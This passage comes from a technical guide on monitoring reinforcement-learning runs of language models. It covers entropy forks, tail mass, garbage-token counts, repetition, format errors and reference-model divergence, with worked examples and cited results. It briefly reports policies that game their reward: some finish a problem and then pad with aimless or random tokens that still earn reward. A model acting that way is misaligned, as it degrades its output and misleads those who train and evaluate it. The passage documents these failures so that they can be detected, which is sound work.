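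The two word lists may differ partly because the teams made them differently. Wang and colleagues ranked words by average entropy in a model that had already learned to reason at length, while Huang and colleagues looked at the most extreme positions in a base model. A common symbol can appear often among those positions even if its average entropy is moderate. In any case, a high-entropy position isn't always a decision about method.

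*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) disabled tokens during generation in a distilled model and measured the effect on performance. The distillation trained a student model to match a teacher's probabilities on text the student wrote. The tokens that mattered most occurred at every level of entropy, and on the MATH-500 benchmark the correlation between a token's importance and its entropy was below 0.07 in absolute value. This doesn't contradict the idea of forks, since a reasoning step can be indispensable without offering any choice. But it means that noise at low-entropy positions can hurt performance.

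### Testing a fork by replacing its token

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, use a more direct test of whether a position matters. They replace the sampled token with its most likely alternative, generate several continuations from each version and compare how often they reach the right answer:

effect = accuracy after the original token − accuracy after the replacement

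At policy A's fork, six of eight attempts succeeded after one opening and two of eight after the other, so the effect is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The effect should be close to zero for a choice between "so" and "thus". With eight continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so an average over many positions is more reliable than the result at a single position.

Deng and colleagues found that entropy was high at the beginning and end of responses. Replacing high-entropy tokens changed accuracy substantially near the beginning but had little effect near the end. The late tokens also had higher entropy in wrong responses than in correct ones. A rise in entropy near the beginning is therefore more likely to reflect different approaches, while one near the end may just reflect doubt about the answer. Late tokens can still be useful for training, because giving them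 extra weight produced better accuracy than giving extra weight to early ones.

### Why neighbouring high-entropy tokens may be one decision

Counting high-entropy tokens can overstate the number of separate choices in a response, because these tokens tend to be close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) generates alternative continuations from selected points in a response. When those points were the highest-entropy tokens, 23.6% of pairs were no more than 5% of the response's length apart, compared with 8.9% for random points.

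They tested the consequences on the 2026 AIME with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each problem, they generated one response, selected four branching points in it and generated four new continuations from each. The pass rate is the percentage of problems with at least one correct response among the 17, averaged over five repetitions.

| How the branching points were chosen | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 10.0 |
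| Highest token entropy | 12.0 |
| Highest token entropy, at least 5% of the response apart | 14.0 |
| Highest token entropy, at least 10% apart | 15.3 |
| Start of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3 |

Forcing the branching points apart helped even though the selection still used token entropy. But the exam has only 30 problems, so five repetitions give 150 attempts, and the difference between 12.0 and 15.3 is five correct attempts. The comparison also tested only where to branch during generation, so it doesn't show that spreading entropy out would improve training.

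Branching at the original high-entropy points produced the most varied text right after each branch, as measured by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but it solved fewer problems than branching at evenly spaced points. When monitoring a run, averaging entropy over each sentence before counting high-entropy regions would keep ten uncertain words in one sentence from being counted as ten separate decisions.

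### Tail mass and the nucleus entropy gap

Percentiles show where entropy rises, but not which possible tokens gained the probability. For that we need a set of plausible tokens at each position. Let S be the 95% nucleus of a frozen earlier model that has read the same prompt and text so far. The tail mass is the probability that the current policy gives to everything else:

m = Σ p(v), over all tokens v outside S

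To find the nucleus entropy, we discard the tail and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1:

q(v) = p(v) / (1 − m), for v in S

H(S) = −Σ q(v) ln q(v)

The nucleus entropy gap is the full token entropy minus H(S). Jiang and colleagues use the same rescaled entropy in SIREN, but they take the nucleus from the policy itself.

Suppose the frozen nucleus contains both sensible tokens at each of policy A's forks, but only the most likely token at A's other positions and at every position in policy B's text. A has no tail mass, so its nucleus entropy is the full 0.173 nats and its gap is zero. B has a tail mass of 1% and a nucleus entropy of zero, so its gap is the full 0.175 nats.

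The gap depends on how scattered the tail is as well as on its size:

gap = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) + m × (tail entropy − nucleus entropy)

Here the tail entropy is the entropy of the discarded tokens after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. For B, the first two terms add to 0.056 nats. The third is 0.01 × 11.93, or 0.119 nats, because the discarded probability is spread over the whole vocabulary.

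Measuring tail mass outside the policy's own nucleus fails when the leak becomes serious. A policy's own 95% nucleus leaves out at most 5% of the probability by definition, so the measured tail mass can never exceed 5%. If B's leak grows to 6%, its favourite token holds only 94%, and the nucleus has to include about 25,000 junk tokens to reach 95% because each has so little probability.

| Probability leaked by B | Tokens in B's own nucleus | Gap with a frozen nucleus | Gap with B's own nucleus |
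|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 4% | 1 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| 6% | about 25,000 | 0.943 | 0.778 |
| 20% | about 114,000 | 2.887 | 0.612 |

As the leak grows from 6% to 20%, the gap from B's own nucleus shrinks. The size of that nucleus signals a problem only after the leak passes 5%. Deng and colleagues call this size the rollout branching factor and use it to measure exploration. It averages 1.25 for policy A and 1 for B with a 1% leak, but a jump into the thousands would be a bad sign.

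The frozen model already has some tail mass, up to 5% at each position, so the engineer should look for changes from the starting value. In a healthy run, tail mass may well fall at first. In a GRPO run that Deng and colleagues examined, the tokens whose entropy dropped fastest during the early gains were unrelated to mathematics, such as "flirt" and "@SuppressWarnings".

Tail mass can also rise because the policy has learned a required format that the original model rarely used. Comparing against a frozen checkpoint from after the policy learned the format would avoid this, if the leak hadn't already begun by then. If the text so far contains junk, the frozen model may become uncertain too, which widens its nucleus and makes the leak look smaller than it is.

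### Useful tokens in the tail

A token that is unlikely under the frozen model can still be a good choice. Suppose the frozen model opens a solution with algebra 97% of the time and with geometry 3%. Algebra alone fills the 95% nucleus, so geometry is in the tail. If geometry works and training raises its probability to 50%, the tail mass at that position rises to 0.5 and the gap to 0.693 nats, even though the policy has learned a better method and has not leaked probability to noise tokens.

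The tail entropy distinguishes this from a leak. It is zero when all the tail's probability is on "geometry" and 11.9 nats when policy B spreads that probability over the vocabulary. An engineer who sees tail mass rising should check how many tokens it is spread across and read some of them.

Huang and colleagues call useful unlikely words such as "wait" and "perhaps" reasoning sparks, and treat words that don't fit the mathematical context, such as "cost" and "fine", as noise. They tracked the average probability of each group during GRPO training, counting only tokens that were among the 64 most likely at their position and had a probability of at most 0.1. The reasoning sparks had a consistently higher average. However, the researchers chose the example words for each group, and they say no threshold separates the two perfectly.

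Their method, Lp-Reg, uses a filter called min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. At their setting of 0.02, the cutoff in the algebra example is 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0194, so geometry passes at 3%, while policy B's stray tokens fall far below the cutoff. When unlikely tokens that pass the filter appear in wrong responses, Lp-Reg discourages training from eliminating them. For monitoring, it would be sensible to use a min-p set from the frozen model alongside the nucleus, since it can keep rare alternatives that a 95% cutoff drops.

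The training results suggest that the filter matters. On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.43 for GRPO and 50.40 for GRPO with an entropy bonus. On Qwen2.5-32B-Base, the corresponding scores were 52.54, 48.56 and 23.32. These are the best scores from each run, so they don't show any later decline. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from Lp-Reg on the 14-billion-parameter model, so that it protected unlikely tokens without separating out the noise, entropy exploded and performance collapsed, with worse results than when unlikely tokens had no protection.

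Lp-Reg's entropy curve is an example of a benign rise. Entropy fell while the model learned basic reasoning patterns, rose gradually as its scores improved, and then levelled off.

The word alone isn't enough to classify a token, however. With the entropy bonus, Huang and colleagues found some instances of "wait" at positions with more than 10 nats of entropy, where the policy spread its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. A "wait" sampled there is nearly as accidental as any other word. With plain GRPO, "wait" became concentrated at positions where the policy was already confident, so it no longer marked a real choice, much like the "so" and "let" templates in the DAPO run. An engineer who only counted these words, without checking the entropy where they occur, would miss both problems.

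*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) combines the two kinds of information by comparing a sampled token's log-probability with the average for its position:

deviation = ln p(v) + H

Either option at one of policy A's forks has a deviation of zero, while a stray token from policy B has a deviation of about −16.4, so the measure makes stray tokens easy to find in an otherwise confident policy. It doesn't help in a full entropy explosion, because every token from a completely uniform policy has a log-probability of exactly −H and therefore a deviation of zero. In that case, the median would already be extremely high.

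Deng and colleagues provide some evidence from whole responses. They gave extra training weight either to responses that were likely under the policy or to unlikely ones. Favouring unlikely responses produced much higher entropy but lower accuracy, and about 7% of the resulting model's responses had quality problems, compared with about 3% when likely responses were favoured.

### Plausible dead ends and truncated sampling

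A token inside the nucleus can still begin a useless line of argument. For example, "Suppose" is a natural word in a proof, but the assumption that follows it may be irrelevant. If a policy starts many such arguments, its upper percentiles rise, its tail mass stays low, and its entropy looks like policy A's. The replacement test can show that these choices don't affect success, but we have to read or group complete solutions to find out whether they lead to different methods.

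Top-p sampling can conceal a leak during training, just as it would keep policy B's benchmark responses clean. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* generated its training responses with a top-p setting of 0.95, under which policy B would write no stray tokens while its leak stayed below 5%. At 6%, some stray tokens would enter the nucleus and make up about 1% of the sampled tokens, or about ten in a 1,000-token response. Entropy computed after truncation would also hide the leak, since B's entropy would stay at zero until the leak reached 5%. The logging code should therefore compute entropy and tail mass from the full distribution, before truncation.

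## Counting garbage tokens, repetition and broken format

Computing tail mass requires the full next-token distribution at every position, which a training log may not keep. The sampled text is nearly always available, and an engineer can count the stray tokens, repeated passages and unreadable tool calls in it. Stray tokens are sampled from the tail, so counting them can reveal even a very small tail mass. If one token in 100,000 is a stray of policy B's kind, average entropy rises by only about 0.0002 nats, but an engineer can still find the strays in the text.

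### A rule for garbage tokens

A garbage token is a sampled token with no sensible reading in its context. To count such tokens automatically, we need a rule, and a low probability is not enough. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, their min-p filter discarded ordinary words such as "We", "also" and "that". A safer rule counts a token v only if

p_ref(v) < τ, and v fails a lexical check

where p_ref is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

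The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a reasoning model from the company Zyphra, uses a similar rule with a cutoff 2 nats below the log-probability of a uniform choice. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, τ is e^(−2)/152,064, or about 9 in 10 million. Policy B's stray tokens fall below τ, with a probability of about 0.7 in 10 million each. As with the nucleus, the probabilities should come from a frozen model, because under the policy's own probabilities B's stray tokens would rise above τ once the leak passed 13.5%.

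For the lexical part, Zyphra uses a token's ID number as a proxy for rarity and logs the share of sampled tokens in the top 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the ID range. Its engineers say that a rise in these shares often precedes other signs of failure. Logging them takes almost no compute, but even the top 10% band would miss nine in ten of policy B's stray tokens, because they are spread evenly over the vocabulary.

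A fuller lexical check would flag a token if it is a reserved token that should never appear in text, produces an invalid character, belongs to an unexpected script, or forms a word that the policy did not use at the start of the run. A dictionary can't replace the last test because recurring nonsense can include real English words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" in a training experiment described below.

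The check should also exempt notation. The token categories in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) would serve as a starting list. The paper classifies whitespace, brackets, runs of punctuation, markdown markers and LaTeX commands as formatting, and single letters such as x and n as variables. It also classifies special tokens as formatting, but a monitor should exempt only those the format requires.

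Counting invalid characters works best after decoding the whole response, because some tokenizers split a rare character across several tokens, and each piece looks invalid when decoded alone.

To detect language switches, Deng and colleagues flag any response that contains a Chinese character. This rule would catch three of the seven examples of gibberish that Zyphra prints. The other four are two unused special tokens, a Canadian syllabic character and an Ethiopic character. A better rule would flag any script that appears in neither the prompt nor a short list of scripts expected for the task, which for mathematics would include Greek.

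### How much text to count

At one garbage token per 100,000, a batch of 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each contains about 10. Someone who reads 20 of those responses has an 82% chance of seeing none. If the rate triples, that chance is still 55%, while the count for the whole batch rises to about 30.

If garbage tokens occur independently, a batch that averages 10 will reach 20 or more about once in 290 batches, and one that averages 30 will do so 98% of the time. An alarm at 20 would therefore detect a rise in the average from 10 to 30 almost at once. But in practice the tokens cluster, because one can lead to others, and a single ruined response might contain hundreds. Logging the number of affected responses as well as the number of tokens shows whether the problem is widespread.

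At these rates, false positives can hide a real increase. A rule that wrongly flags one sound token in 10,000 adds about 100 to every batch, with random variation of about 10 either way. A real increase from 10 to 20 per batch would not stand out from that variation in a single batch, but it would show in an average over about ten.

Zyphra's examples show that leaks like policy B's occur in real training. At the flagged positions, the three most likely tokens held a median of 70% of the probability, and the top one was usually a sensible continuation, most often "the". The policy sampled one of a very large number of bad tokens instead. Responses with gibberish also tended to have higher entropy before the flagged token, which Zyphra suggests may be because the problems were harder.

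### Repetition and responses that never end

A policy caught in a loop gives its next token a very high probability, because the text so far contains the same passage several times. Repetition is therefore a low-entropy failure, and it can spread while average entropy is rising. Suppose a policy's tokens average 0.2 nats. If a tenth of them fall into loops at 0.01 nats and the rest rise to 0.3, the average goes up to 0.27. Sentence duplication rose during the entropy eruptions in agent training.

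In a pilot for *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a model that transcribes documents, raising the sampling temperature made responses that hit the length limit rarer, which fits the idea that random draws break loops. In early training runs at a temperature of 1.0, such responses were rare, yet repetition under greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) did not decrease. Other settings differed between those runs, so temperature may not be the whole explanation. Monitoring only training rollouts could miss loops that users will see at lower temperatures, so some of the monitored responses should come from greedy decoding.

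The simplest counter is the one that Li and colleagues used, the fraction of sentences that repeat within a response. It misses loops without sentence breaks, such as a run of brackets. Counting n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) covers those:

repeated share = 1 − distinct n-grams / all n-grams

If a 1,000-token response consists of one 20-token sentence written 50 times, it has 991 ten-token sequences but at most 20 distinct ones, so its repeated share is at least about 98%. Ordinary mathematics also repeats expressions, so the useful measure is how much the repeated share has changed since the start of the run.

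Compression is a more general measure, because a compressor replaces repeated passages with short references to the earlier copy. Zyphra divides each response into fixed-size chunks and computes for each

ratio = (compressed bytes − flush overhead) / raw bytes of the token IDs

where the flush overhead is the few bytes that the compressor adds to close a chunk. Working in chunks matters for long responses. A 2,000-token loop in an 80,000-token response is only 2.5% of the text and would barely change a ratio computed over the whole.

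Zyphra's compressor looks back only 1,024 bytes, or 256 tokens if each token ID takes four bytes, so it would miss a model repeating the same 400-token argument. The sentence count would catch that repetition. Checking for a low compression ratio also misses garbage, because random tokens compress badly and raise the ratio.

The share of responses cut off at the length limit is easy to log but has more than one cause. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning, separates loops from long but unfinished work by searching backwards from the cut-off point for repeated content. The repeat ratio is the proportion of cut-off responses that contain such repetition. If more responses are cut off while this ratio stays low, the policy may need a higher length limit.

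Some of these responses already contain the right answer. *Part I* also describes weaker models that solve the problem, then generate aimless text until the limit and still receive a reward of 1. Counting the tokens after the final answer would detect this, as well as a policy whose extra randomness is in text the checker doesn't evaluate.

### Broken format and tool calls

Format errors are the easiest to count because a parser either accepts the text or rejects it. For mathematics, Deng and colleagues count how often the command that boxes the final answer appears in a response. A response without the command is unfinished or doesn't follow the instructions, and a response that uses it more than once shows that the policy hedged or started again.

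Li and colleagues call an agent's trajectory valid only if every tool call has correct syntax, the expected argument types and the proper special tokens. This standard gets harder to meet as trajectories grow. If 99% of calls are correctly formed, a trajectory with 5 calls is valid 95% of the time and one with 20 calls only 82%, so the share of valid trajectories can fall even if the policy writes each call as well as before. Logging failures per call removes this effect.

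Deng and colleagues tracked three quality problems: broken format, garbled or repetitive text, and mixed languages. All three became less common early in their GRPO run, when entropy was falling. An increase later in a run therefore means the policy is moving away from something it had already learned.

### Published rules for discarding bad responses

Several reports give exact rules for removing bad responses, though most of them clean a fixed training set instead of acting on live rollouts.

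| Source | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* | Any chunk has a compression ratio below 0.05 | The response's task reward becomes zero |
| *JT-DA* (2025), on a data-analysis model | Repeat count for 10-grams above 20 | The filter removes the reasoning trace from the training data |
| *Minerva* (2026), on a cybersecurity model | At least 30 tokens, and over a threshold for repeated n-grams, repeated windows or near-duplicate sentences | The filter rejects the trace for self-distillation |
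| *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) | The same action with the same arguments three times in a row, or a file-reading command 20 or more times in a row | The filter removes the trajectory from the training data |
| *INTELLECT-3* (2025), on a model of over 100 billion parameters | Any token's training-engine probability, divided by its sampling-engine probability, is below 0.00001 | The trainer leaves the whole rollout out of the update |

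Zyphra applies its rule before computing advantages, even if the checker has accepted the final answer. The imitation-learning filter has a similar purpose. Its trajectories had all passed their unit tests, but training on the repetitive ones still severely degraded performance. The INTELLECT-3 rule targets mismatch between engines. It would not catch policy B's stray tokens, because the ratio is 1 when both engines assign a token the same tiny probability.

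None of these reliably detects garbled text. Zyphra found its gibberish detector useful as a metric but not precise or sensitive enough to zero rewards or mask tokens. Precision matters because, if a false alarm zeroes the reward of one response in a group of eight correct ones, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and penalises every token in it.

Zyphra recommends preventing the draws instead, using min-p sampling with a threshold of 0.00001 times the top token's probability. On its most degraded test checkpoint, this cut the share of flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1%. For training, Zyphra advises recording which tokens the filter kept so that the training engine can rescale the probabilities the same way. Like top-p sampling, min-p hides a leak without repairing it, so a team using it will have to rely on tail mass instead of the garbage count.

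### Odd text that might be useful

Text that looks damaged can still contain an argument. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) pruned reasoning traces to 70% of their length. Of the pruned traces, 96.1% had minor corruption, such as missing punctuation or function words, but 67.1% were rated directly usable and none unusable. These ratings measure text quality, not how well a model would reason with the text.

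Researchers disagree about whether models benefit from their own illegible reasoning. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported high illegibility in DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and argued that models still get some use from such text. In *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code but a different hosting company. Both runs collected three responses to each of 100 difficult science questions and used GPT-4o to judge how illegible they were.

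| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

On questions where the original responses averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of those from the second host. Much of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from how the first company served the model. Jose accepted this and agreed that the paper does not support some of its claims.

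The rerun doesn't prove that illegible text is useless. As Jose replied, it may be worse than clear reasoning but still better than none, and nostalgebraist had not tested removing it. In Jose's comparison of 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility had little overall correlation with correctness, but on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with it. The episode is a reason to try the same checkpoint in a second sampling engine before attributing a burst of garbage to the policy.

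In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain of Thought*, participants in the SPAR research programme trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a sampling temperature of 1.5 and an entropy coefficient of 0.005. In several runs, odd tokens became steadily more common while accuracy held or improved. Little or no such text appeared when they removed the entropy bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3. The same odd tokens often recurred across independent runs, which policy B's uniform leak would not produce, so each token's frequency is worth comparing with its frequency at the start of training.

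The researchers judged that these tokens didn't help solve the problem, since the plain-language text between them contained all the necessary reasoning. When they instead rewarded the policy for moving away from its reference model, it often solved the problem normally and then appended long runs of random or repeated tokens.

Useless tokens can be harmful. Zyphra found that gibberish tends to reinforce itself because responses that contain it still earn rewards. One reader of the SPAR project suggested that a policy that keeps producing odd tokens will eventually start to use them. Another described runs with a target response length in which the reasoning decayed into rambling sentences. These were made of ordinary English words, so no lexical check would flag them. A language model can judge such text, and both Deng and colleagues and the SPAR researchers used one, but Jose received feedback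 that the judge in that study inflated the scores of reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

### Deletion and replacement tests

We can find out whether odd tokens do any work by taking them out. Cut a response just after a flagged passage, make a second copy without the passage, and let the policy finish both several times:

effect = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without it

A positive effect means the passage helps, a negative effect means it hurts, and an effect near zero means the policy doesn't use it. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) used a similar keep-or-remove comparison on single tokens after which the chance of success drops. Removing one such token restored much of the lost performance. The damage isn't always permanent, since one response contained two of these tokens but still reached the right answer after the words "But wait".

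Deng and colleagues' replacement test replaces the sampled token with the most likely alternative. It also suits stray tokens, because it keeps the sentence intact and Zyphra's examples suggest that the alternative will usually be a sensible word. Deletion is better for long passages, where there is no obvious substitute.

Both versions can fail to identify useful text, because the policy may redo the missing work in its continuation. Comparing the lengths of the continuations can hint at whether this happened. A stricter version deletes every flagged passage from a finished chain of reasoning and has the policy write only the final answer. Any deletion leaves a gap that may itself lower accuracy, so the test needs a control that deletes the same amount of ordinary text from similar places. If accuracy drops by 6 points without the flagged text and by 5 in the control, the flagged text probably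 contributed little to the answer.

Like the replacement test, this one needs an average over many passages. With eight continuations on each side and accuracy near 50%, averaging over 200 passages from different responses reduces the standard error to about 0.018, enough to detect an effect of around 4 percentage points. This requires 3,200 continuations, so it makes sense to run the test when a count has risen, and again at later checkpoints if the odd text persists, in case the policy has begun to rely on it.

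## Scoring the policy's outputs under the reference model

The garbage-token rule uses the reference model's probabilities only as a cutoff, but the same frozen model can score every token in a rollout. One forward pass over the finished text gives the probability of each token that the policy sampled. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a token at 90% has a surprise of 0.1 nats and one at 10% has a surprise of 2.3 nats. Reference perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. It is 1 when the reference model assigns every token a probability of 100%, and it grows as the text becomes less likely under that model.

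A policy's outputs should have high perplexity under the reference model if it has begun to write nonsense, but they also do if it has only become more random. We can therefore learn little from the score until we know how much of it comes from the policy's entropy.

### Cross-entropy, entropy and divergence

Let p(v) be the policy's probability for token v at some position and r(v) the reference model's. The expected surprise of a token drawn from the policy is called the cross-entropy, and it splits into two sums:

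−Σᵥ p(v) ln r(v) = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v) + Σᵥ p(v) ln [p(v) / r(v)]

The sum just after the equals sign is the token entropy. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over all positions gives

reference cross-entropy = policy entropy + KL divergence

Suppose policy entropy has risen to 0.50 nats per token. If the cross-entropy is 0.60, the reference perplexity is e^0.60, or 1.8, and the divergence is 0.10. The policy is quite random, but its token probabilities are close to the reference model's. If the cross-entropy is 1.40, the perplexity is 4.1 and the divergence is 0.90. Most of the cross-entropy then comes from tokens that are far more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

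Perplexity can also rise while the divergence stays the same. If the divergence remains at 0.10 and entropy climbs from 0.25 to 0.50, perplexity goes from 1.4 to 1.8 although the policy is no further from the reference model. Falling entropy can also offset a growing divergence. If entropy drops from 0.50 to 0.20 while the divergence grows from 0.10 to 0.40, perplexity is 1.8 both before and after. Plotting entropy and divergence as separate curves is therefore better than plotting perplexity alone.

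The subtraction works only if the rollouts are sampled from the same distribution whose entropy the code logs. Suppose a policy is identical to the reference model and chooses algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10% of the time. Its entropy is 0.325 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changes the probabilities to about 97.5% and 2.5%, and the average surprise under the reference model falls to 0.16 nats. Subtracting the logged entropy then gives a divergence of −0.165 nats, which is impossible because a divergence can't be negative. Rollouts for this measurement should be sampled at a temperature of 1 without top-p truncation.

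Another estimate of the divergence needs only the sampled tokens. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, average the difference between each token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. The difference is often negative for a single token, but over many tokens it averages to the divergence. A trainer that penalises KL divergence already computes these values. Some recipes drop the penalty, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) did when it compared training algorithms. A team using such a recipe would have to load a reference model just for monitoring.

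### New reasoning is surprising too

A high divergence doesn't always mean that something is wrong. The earlier policies A and B have nearly the same entropy. Suppose the reference model matches A except at A's forks, where A gives algebra and geometry equal probability and the reference model gives them 97% and 3%. For B, suppose the reference model has the same most likely token but gives every other token a probability of one in a billion.

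| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy (nats) | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Reference cross-entropy (nats) | 0.442 | 0.207 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.269 | 0.032 |
| Reference perplexity | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| 99.5th percentile of surprise (nats) | 3.5 | 20.7 |

Policy A has higher perplexity than policy B and more than eight times the divergence, even though A's variation is useful and B's is noise. This is because A differs substantially from the reference model at every fourth token, while B samples a noise token only once in a hundred. An alarm based on either average would therefore stop A's run instead of B's.

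In most runs, the policy's methods change less than policy A's did. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 16 from a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Two problems are a very small sample, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found the same trend with 16 responses to every problem in several benchmarks. As training continued, the perplexity of the policy's responses under the base model fell.

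The identity explains how this can happen even if the policy is moving away from the base model. A policy that always chooses algebra at the 90/10 choice has an average surprise of 0.105 nats, compared with 0.325 for the reference model's own samples. Its entropy at that choice has fallen to zero, while its divergence from the reference model has risen to only 0.105 nats. Reference perplexity therefore tends to fall in an ordinary run, and a sustained rise is worth investigating, though it may have a good cause.

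*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked reference perplexity during a successful training run. The team trained a model to judge solutions before training it to write them. At each step of the judging stage, they scored ten of its outputs under the model from before reinforcement learning. They treated changes in perplexity as changes in writing style and used accuracy to judge whether the change was an improvement. Their final model averaged 79.8 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.1 for ordinary training. Ten outputs per step can show a broad change of style, but a rare leak would be easy to miss.

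### Surprise quantiles

The last row of the table separates the two policies because the reference model assigns a far lower probability to a stray token than to an unusual but sensible one. A token with a probability of one in a billion has a surprisal of −ln(10⁻⁹), or 20.7 nats, while geometry, at 3%, has a surprisal of 3.5 nats.

A junk token's 20.7 nats barely changes the average over a long response. Suppose ordinary tokens average 0.60 nats and the policy starts replacing some of them with such junk tokens.

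| Junk tokens | Average surprise | Reference perplexity | Junk appears above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 1.82 | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.602 | 1.83 | 99.99th percentile |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.620 | 1.86 | 99.9th percentile |
| 1 in 100 | 0.801 | 2.23 | 99th percentile |

When one token in 1,000 is junk, a typical response of a few thousand tokens contains several of them, but perplexity rises by only 2%, which normal variation between batches could hide. The 99.95th percentile, however, jumps to 20.7 nats.

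A high percentile of token surprise under the reference model reveals junk tokens only if they make up a larger share of the output than the tokens above that percentile. If one token in 1,000 is junk, the 99th percentile won't show it, because 1% of tokens lie above that point. The junk rate isn't known in advance, so it is useful to log several percentiles, along with the share of tokens whose surprise exceeds a fixed threshold.

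A simple bound helps to choose the threshold. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, the tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a billion or less (20.7 nats or more) can together hold at most 152,064 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.015%, of its probability. In text sampled from the reference model, at most about 15 tokens in 100,000 would therefore reach 20.7 nats, and usually far fewer, because many tokens have probabilities much smaller than one in a billion. An engineer can measure the actual share by scoring such text with the same model.

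These quantiles should respond strongly in cases like Jiang and colleagues' failed checkpoint, where training moved probability to meaningless tokens that had almost none before. A new method should mostly raise the middle of the range, around 2 to 7 nats. The boundary isn't sharp, because newly learned format markers can be as unlikely under the reference model as junk, and can also raise tail mass.

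A token's surprisal under the reference model depends on the tokens before it. One stray token may make the ordinary words after it less predictable, which adds to the total surprisal. But if the same odd token keeps recurring, the reference model can predict it from its earlier occurrences, so its surprisal may be 20 nats at its first appearance and very low at its tenth.

### Loops that look like good text

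Repetition is an extreme case of that effect. The reference model, like the policy, assigns each new copy of a looped passage a probability close to 1, so the repeated tokens have a negative log-likelihood near zero. If half of a response's tokens average 0.60 nats and the other half are in a loop at 0.01, the average is 0.305 and the perplexity falls from 1.82 to 1.36. The policy's entropy is also low in the loop, so the divergence doesn't reveal the problem either.

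Loops can offset the effect of junk tokens on the average surprise. With one junk token in 100, the average was 0.801 nats. If a quarter of all tokens then fall into loops at 0.01 nats each, the average returns to 0.60 and perplexity to its starting value, even though the text now contains both junk and loops. The upper quantiles would still show the junk, but only a repetition count would reveal the loops.

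### Changing the reference during a run

During long runs, researchers often replace the reference model with a recent checkpoint so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy too close to its starting point. This resets the divergence to near zero, so its values before and after the reset aren't comparable.

Adding up the divergences between reference resets doesn't give the policy's divergence from the original model. Suppose a policy lowers its probability of choosing algebra from 90% to 50%, the trainer resets the reference, and the policy then goes from 50% to 10%. The two divergences are 0.51 and 0.37 nats, which add to 0.88. The divergence from the original model is 1.76 nats.

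Mei and colleagues recorded divergence throughout a decline in performance, which is rare. They trained models to research questions on the web, with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judging model checks. In a stress test, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in five stages. Each stage started from the previous stage's final policy, which also wrote the new stage's rubrics. The score below is the average over three web-research benchmarks. The perplexity column, which isn't in their paper, follows from the identity if they averaged entropy and KL over tokens in the same way.

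| Stage | Final entropy | Final KL divergence | Implied perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.310 | 3.3 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.094 | 3.6 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.086 | 3.9 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.066 | 3.4 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 0.055 | 3.8 | No usable model |

The divergence fell at every stage, including the one in which the score dropped by more than half. Mei and colleagues conclude that it is a poor stopping criterion because it measured drift from the preceding policy, not the original model. The implied perplexity is no better, since it was lower after the fourth stage than after the successful second and third.

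The fifth stage had the lowest final divergence, but that number is misleading for another reason. The divergence spiked to 0.742 during training, and then the four rollouts for each prompt became nearly identical. Their advantages fell to zero, and the KL penalty pulled the broken policy back towards its reference.

A separate frozen copy of the original model, used only for monitoring, would avoid the problem of resets, but it might still have missed part of this decline. Mei and colleagues describe the fourth model's outputs as grammatical but irrelevant to the question. The reference model is also given the question, so it should assign a low probability to the first irrelevant sentence, but it may assign higher probabilities to later sentences that follow naturally from it.

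### Averaging over responses of different lengths

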